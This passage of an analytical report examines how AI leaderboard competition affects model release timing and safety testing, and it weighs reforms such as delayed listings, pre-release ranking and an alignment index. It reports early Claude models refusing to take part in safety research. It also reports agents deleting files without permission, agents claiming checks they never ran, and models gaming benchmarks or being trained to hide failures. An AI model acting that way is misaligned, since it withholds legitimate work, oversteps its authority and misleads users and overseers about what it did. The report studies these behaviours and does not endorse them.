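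In other ways the announcement looked like a normal launch. Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't releasing commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It also published benchmark scores. The model scored 97.6% on the 2026 US mathematics olympiad, compared with 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to the software vendor WaveSpeed. Arena ranks only public models, so it never listed Mythos Preview.

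Anthropic still got much of the credit for leading. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called Mythos Preview the company's most capable model and put the decision to withhold it in the headline. Anthropic also earned some income from the model. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6.

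But Anthropic gave up little on Arena by waiting. Opus 4.6 already led the text board that April, so listing Mythos Preview could only have replaced one Anthropic leader with another. A developer in second place would have had more to lose by waiting. A gain of 55 percentage points on an olympiad also impresses people without a leaderboard, while a developer with a 7-point Arena lead over its rival has nothing comparable to announce.

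Google was in a similar position in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro took first place on Arena while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version with stronger reasoning, was still in safety testing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Both companies could hold back a stronger model because a weaker one already led the leaderboard.

Anthropic later released most of what it had withheld. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 63 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. By September, the public Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 were the same model with different safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Fable 5.1 refuses high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to an Opus model, while Mythos 5.1 answers more of them for vetted users. A developer that releases two versions like this can earn a leaderboard rank and still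 restrict the most dangerous uses. But anyone with an account can then try to get around the public version's safeguards, so rushing the work on them would be especially risky.

A developer can get credit from a published score for open weights it hasn't released. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) named Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro the top open-weight model on its Intelligence Index, but noted that Moonshot had not yet released the weights.

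### Many boards with different leaders

On 27 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led Arena's text board but was sixth on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 5.5 was first on the index with 58 points, GPT-6 Astra was second with 57, and Argon had 50. Four weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis had put Argon level with Astra, but it then moved to a new version of the index, which dropped three tests, added two and upgraded three others. Google therefore lost ground to OpenAI even though neither company had changed its model.

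Other leaderboards rank different models first. In April, Doroshenko's digest of leaderboards listed Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro first in a test of whether a model changes its judgement when the order of two answers is reversed. A Google research agent led a test of searching for information.

Having more leaderboards makes each first place matter less, but it also gives developers more leads to take or defend. I expect the first effect to be stronger for OpenAI and Google, which nearly always lead at least one board, than for a small developer that is good at one thing. A company that makes only video models, for example, can't make up for losing first place in video by leading in web development.

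### Distrust, private tests and scarce chips

Meta's Llama 4 episode and the criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, both in 2025, gave buyers good reason to trust rankings less. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that AI developers found their models could score well by playing to a benchmark's rules without having the ability it was meant to measure. It also reports that companies are no longer satisfied with standard scores and want to know which model suits their own work.

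Developers still care about Arena despite this distrust. Eight months after the Llama 4 launch, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company should be at the top of it. Arena has also profited from the demand for better evidence. According to the research firm Sacra, businesses can pay Arena to compare models on their own kinds of task.

Such private tests probably weaken the pressure more than distrust does. A company that takes a month to try three models on its own documents won't choose one because it launched a few days earlier. It may also learn things that a rank leaves out, such as the full cost of using a model. Arena has found that some models with low list prices cost more in practice, because they take more steps or need more attempts to satisfy the user. Another Arena study tested 21 combinations of a coding model and the software that runs it. The choice of software could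 change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar, so a buyer has to test the whole set-up to learn what it will cost.

Limited computing power should also make first place less attractive, since a developer that can't serve new customers gains little from attracting them. There is little direct evidence for this. OpenAI postponed other projects during its code red partly because it couldn't hurry everything at once, and the high price of Mythos Preview is consistent with the model being expensive to run, but Anthropic's stated reason for restricting it was safety. A chip shortage also doesn't stop a developer from getting a rank, because a few hundred battles a day take very little computing power and the developer can limit public demand with high prices or usage caps.

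### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* asked for

In 2025, Singh and colleagues recommended five changes to Arena to make its ranking fairer. Most of them would have little effect on release dates. The middle column describes Arena's rules in the second half of 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's response | Likely effect on release dates |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, with no right to withdraw it | Not adopted. Developers still get private scores and can withdraw unreleased models | Could go either way |
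| Set a public limit on private variants | Not adopted. Developers may test several, as capacity allows | Fewer launches based on a lucky lead |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | Not adopted. Arena gives reasons for retiring models but sets no equal rates | Almost none |
| Choose battles according to where more votes would reduce uncertainty most | Not adopted in this form. Models usually have equal chances, with adjustments | New models might get a reliable rank sooner |
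| List every retired model publicly | Adopted | None |

The first recommendation, that Arena publish every private score, would have the largest effect. A developer could show that it had the best model without releasing it, and could then take its time over safety tests. But rivals would also learn weeks in advance how strong the next launch would be, and a company that expected to lose first place might release its own model sooner.

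Developers would probably also test less on Arena, since one bad variant could embarrass them. The largest developers could instead compare variants privately with their own users, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT, but a startup has too few users to do this.

A limit on variants would mainly reduce the effect of luck. A developer with three variants is much less likely than one with 27 to get a misleadingly high score and conclude that it could take first place by launching now. But a limit of three would also restrict a developer with ten distinct ideas.

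### Shared ranks

Arena could go back to letting models with similar scores share a rank. Under its old rule, the top three models in the week of 16–22 November 2026 would have tied for first, with Meta's Muse Wonder right on the boundary. The three Anthropic models below them would have tied for third. A developer 5 points behind the leader would have less reason to rush out a slightly better version, because it might already be able to advertise first place.

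However, the old rule favors new models, because they have fewer votes and therefore wider confidence intervals. The lower end of Gemini 4 Carbon's interval was 1517 that week, so another model needed an interval reaching at least 1517 to share first place. An established model with a margin of ±5 would need a score of 1512. A model with only 1,000 votes would have a margin of about ±20 and need only 1497. The rule would therefore reward early release, since a new model could score 15 points lower than an established one and still be announced as joint first for a week or two.

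Arena could fix this by ranking only models whose margins of error are below, say, 5 points, and listing the rest as unranked. Journalists could still sort the models by score and name a single winner. Buyers would lose some information, since the model with the higher score is more likely to be better even when its lead is within the margin of error.

### A delay before listing

Leaderboard operators could also wait before listing a new model, perhaps for 30 days after its public release, and count only votes cast after the release. Developers then couldn't put a rank in a launch announcement.

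A fixed delay between a model's release and its ranking wouldn't remove the reason to release early. If every model waits 30 days, a developer that releases a week sooner still gets its rank a week sooner, and its expected time in first place is unchanged because its rivals wait just as long. The delay would weaken the pressure only to the extent that a rank is worth less 30 days after launch.

Listing new models on fixed dates would change more. If Arena updated the board every 90 days, a developer whose model was ready 10 days after an update could test it for 80 days without losing any time on the leaderboard. But if the model was ready 10 days before an update, four weeks of tests would delay its listing by 90 days. Fixed dates would therefore relieve the pressure for most of the year and concentrate it just before each update, much as Google's annual conference did for OpenAI in 2024.

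A third version would start the waiting period before release. The developer would give Arena a finished model, and Arena would publish its rank 60 days later if the model was public by then. Four weeks of safety tests within those 60 days would not reduce the model's time in first place. But a developer that found a fault would have to change the model. If the changed model had to start the 60 days again, the developer might prefer to leave the fault in. If it didn't, the developer could use the time to retune the model for voters. Arena would need to allow small safety fixes without restarting the 60 days, and check that the developer had changed nothing else.

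All these delays would make the board less useful to buyers. If the top model typically keeps its place for 35 to 63 days, a 60-day wait means that many models would get their rank after a better one had come out.

Arena has moved in the opposite direction. In July 2026 it introduced AutoEval, which gives models an immediate rating while human votes accumulate. This lets more developers have a rating on launch day, including those that did no private tests. The immediate rating may also be less reliable. Arena reported in September that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do, although a rating system can try to correct for that.

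### No rank without a safety report

Arena could also refuse to rank a model until its developer had published a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days before its model card, so under this rule it would have had to publish the card sooner, launch later or go unranked for those 22 days. The Mythos Preview card shows that a developer can publish a long report before any general release.

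This is probably the easiest change to make, because Arena already checks that a model is public and could check for a document too. It's also the easiest for developers to satisfy without doing much. Outside experts found Google's model card sparse when it did appear, so Arena would have to decide how much detail to require. A university group with a small open-weight model would find the paperwork harder than Google would. The rule should prevent rushed testing, but a developer in a hurry might cut the tests short to finish the report.

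A stricter version could require leaderboards to confirm that outside testers have had the final model for a minimum period, such as three weeks, before ranking it. This would directly protect time for testing, but there are few qualified testers, and any delay by them would hold up the ranking of every model in the queue.

### Ranks for unreleased models

If trusted evaluators could rank unreleased models, a developer wouldn't have to release a model to prove that it was ahead. Some evaluators already get the pre-release access this would require. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models for the UK's AI Security Institute, to see whether they would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but the early Opus 4.5 and another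 Claude model often refused to take part in the safety research.

A government institute could run ordinary capability tests under the same arrangement and publish a rank. In April 2026, this would have given Anthropic an independent score for Mythos Preview in place of its own figures. It could also remove one of the main reasons for a company in second place to release a model before the safeguards are ready.

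The drawback of scoring models before release is that no one else could check the scores independently. The released model could also differ from the one that earned the score, as happened with OpenAI's o3. An evaluator could require the developer to submit the released version as well, and delete the old score if the two differed. Until then, buyers would have to trust an evaluator that depends on developers for access and might not get the next model if it published an unflattering rank.

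The race could also move to an earlier stage. Developers would compete to submit models to the evaluator first, rather than to release them first, and rivals would learn from an early rank what was coming. That still seems safer than a rushed release, because a hurried submission reaches a few testers rather than millions of people. But a rival with no strong unreleased model to submit might respond by releasing what it had.

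Crowd rankings would be hard to run confidentially. Arena's method needs thousands of strangers to use a model, and a small confidential panel would have trouble producing enough votes to distinguish the top models.

### Agent Arena

The changes above alter the rules for entering a leaderboard, but not what it measures. Arena has also started to rank models on different qualities. In June 2026, it launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard for agents. In one week, users gave the agents about 160,000 tasks, such as fixing a program or preparing a spreadsheet.

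Users don't vote between two answers here. The site gives each session a randomly chosen model and records what happens. At launch it measured five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the model carried out corrections to the user's satisfaction
- how quickly it recovered from its own errors on the command line
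- whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist

For each signal, Arena calculates:

effect of a model = its average result − the average result of all models, each counted equally

If users confirm success in 70% of one model's tasks and the average for all models is 60%, the model's effect on that signal is +10 percentage points. The headline score is the average of the model's effects on the signals. Because the site assigns models at random, a model can't score higher by attracting users who have easier tasks.

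A chart of quality against cost can have several winners at once, so a developer can lose first place and still have the best model at its price. On 13 August, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, +12.19%, at an average cost of $1.78 per task, according to Arena (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol followed with +10.86% at $1.38, and one version of GPT-5.5 had +7.73% at $0.74. No other model had both a higher score and a lower cost than any of these three.

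Arena has since redefined two of the signals. The correction signal used to measure only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. According to Arena's changelog, the signal has also counted getting things right the first time since 30 September. On 12 October, Arena made a similar change to the command-line signal, which had excluded sessions without errors. Many models changed position as a result. Both changes favour developers that find faults before release over those that release a model that apologizes for its mistakes and fixes them well.

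### The Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026, Arena added the Alignment Index, which ranks models by how well they keep to what users want. It covers three kinds of failure in real agent sessions: doing things the user didn't authorize, misattributing statements or facts, and claiming that unfinished work is done. The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth, IT之家 reports. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't run.

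In *The missing column*, the blogger fargento proposed that every model announcement include an easily understood alignment score, after finding no standard one for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) is a research version of this idea. It ranks 24 models on 904 scenarios covering honesty, safety and four other areas, and found that a single general factor explained much of the variation between models.

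A reliability ranking could give developers a reason to delay a release. A week of safety work usually doesn't raise a model's score on Arena's text board, and the developer loses a week in first place. But a week spent teaching a model not to delete people's files should raise its score on the Alignment Index. If the score rises by more than rivals gain in that week, waiting gives the developer more time in first place.

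How much another month of work adds to a model's score depends on the measure. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* finds that all models succeed at least once in several attempts far more often than they succeed every time. Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of attempts and each attempt is independent. Over five attempts, it succeeds at least once 99.97% of the time, but succeeds in all five only 33% of the time. If another month of work raises its success rate to 90%, the first figure hardly changes, while the second rises to 59%. A leaderboard based on the second figure would reward that month's work far more.

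The Alignment Index is limited in what it can reward, though. It averages about 3,300 sessions per model, so a failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions has a 72% chance of not appearing, however much damage it would do. The index also measures only what goes wrong when ordinary people ask for ordinary things. Testing whether a model helps someone make a weapon wouldn't improve the model's position, so a developer that ran those tests would still lose time in first place.

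Near-ties would be common here as well. If a model fails in 2% of 3,300 sessions, the margin of error is about half a percentage point either way, a quarter of the failure rate. Developers could also train a model to avoid the failures Arena looks for, or to hide them better. Arena would then have to keep changing its definitions, as it has on Agent Arena.

Arena also reports that alignment has improved from one generation of models to the next. If newer models generally do better, the quickest way for a developer to move up the index may be to release its next model, and the index becomes another leaderboard that a new model can top. The index would slow releases only if extra work on a finished model improved a developer's score more than releasing the next model would, and Arena hasn't published that comparison.
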